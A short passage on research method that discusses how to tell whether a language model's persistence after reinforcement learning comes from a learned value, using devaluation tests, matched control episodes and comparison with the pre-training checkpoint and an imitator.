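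*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) compared a language model before and after one run of reinforcement learning on the maze of Han and colleagues. After training, the model's activations predicted the remaining reward considerably better, and the measured direction had a stronger local influence on behaviour. But the reading still depended on the preceding history. In a devaluation test, a change in the reading could therefore reflect the extra encounters with the pellet instead of its new value, so the control episodes need equally long encounters with the other pellet.

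For language models, the copy saved just before reinforcement learning is an especially useful comparison. If it already favours the action and ignores the devaluation as much as the trained model does, the persistence cannot come from a value learned during reinforcement learning. If the persistence appears only afterwards, the researcher can compare the trained model with an imitator made from the same copy. The imitator starts with the same knowledge from pretraining but never receives the reward.
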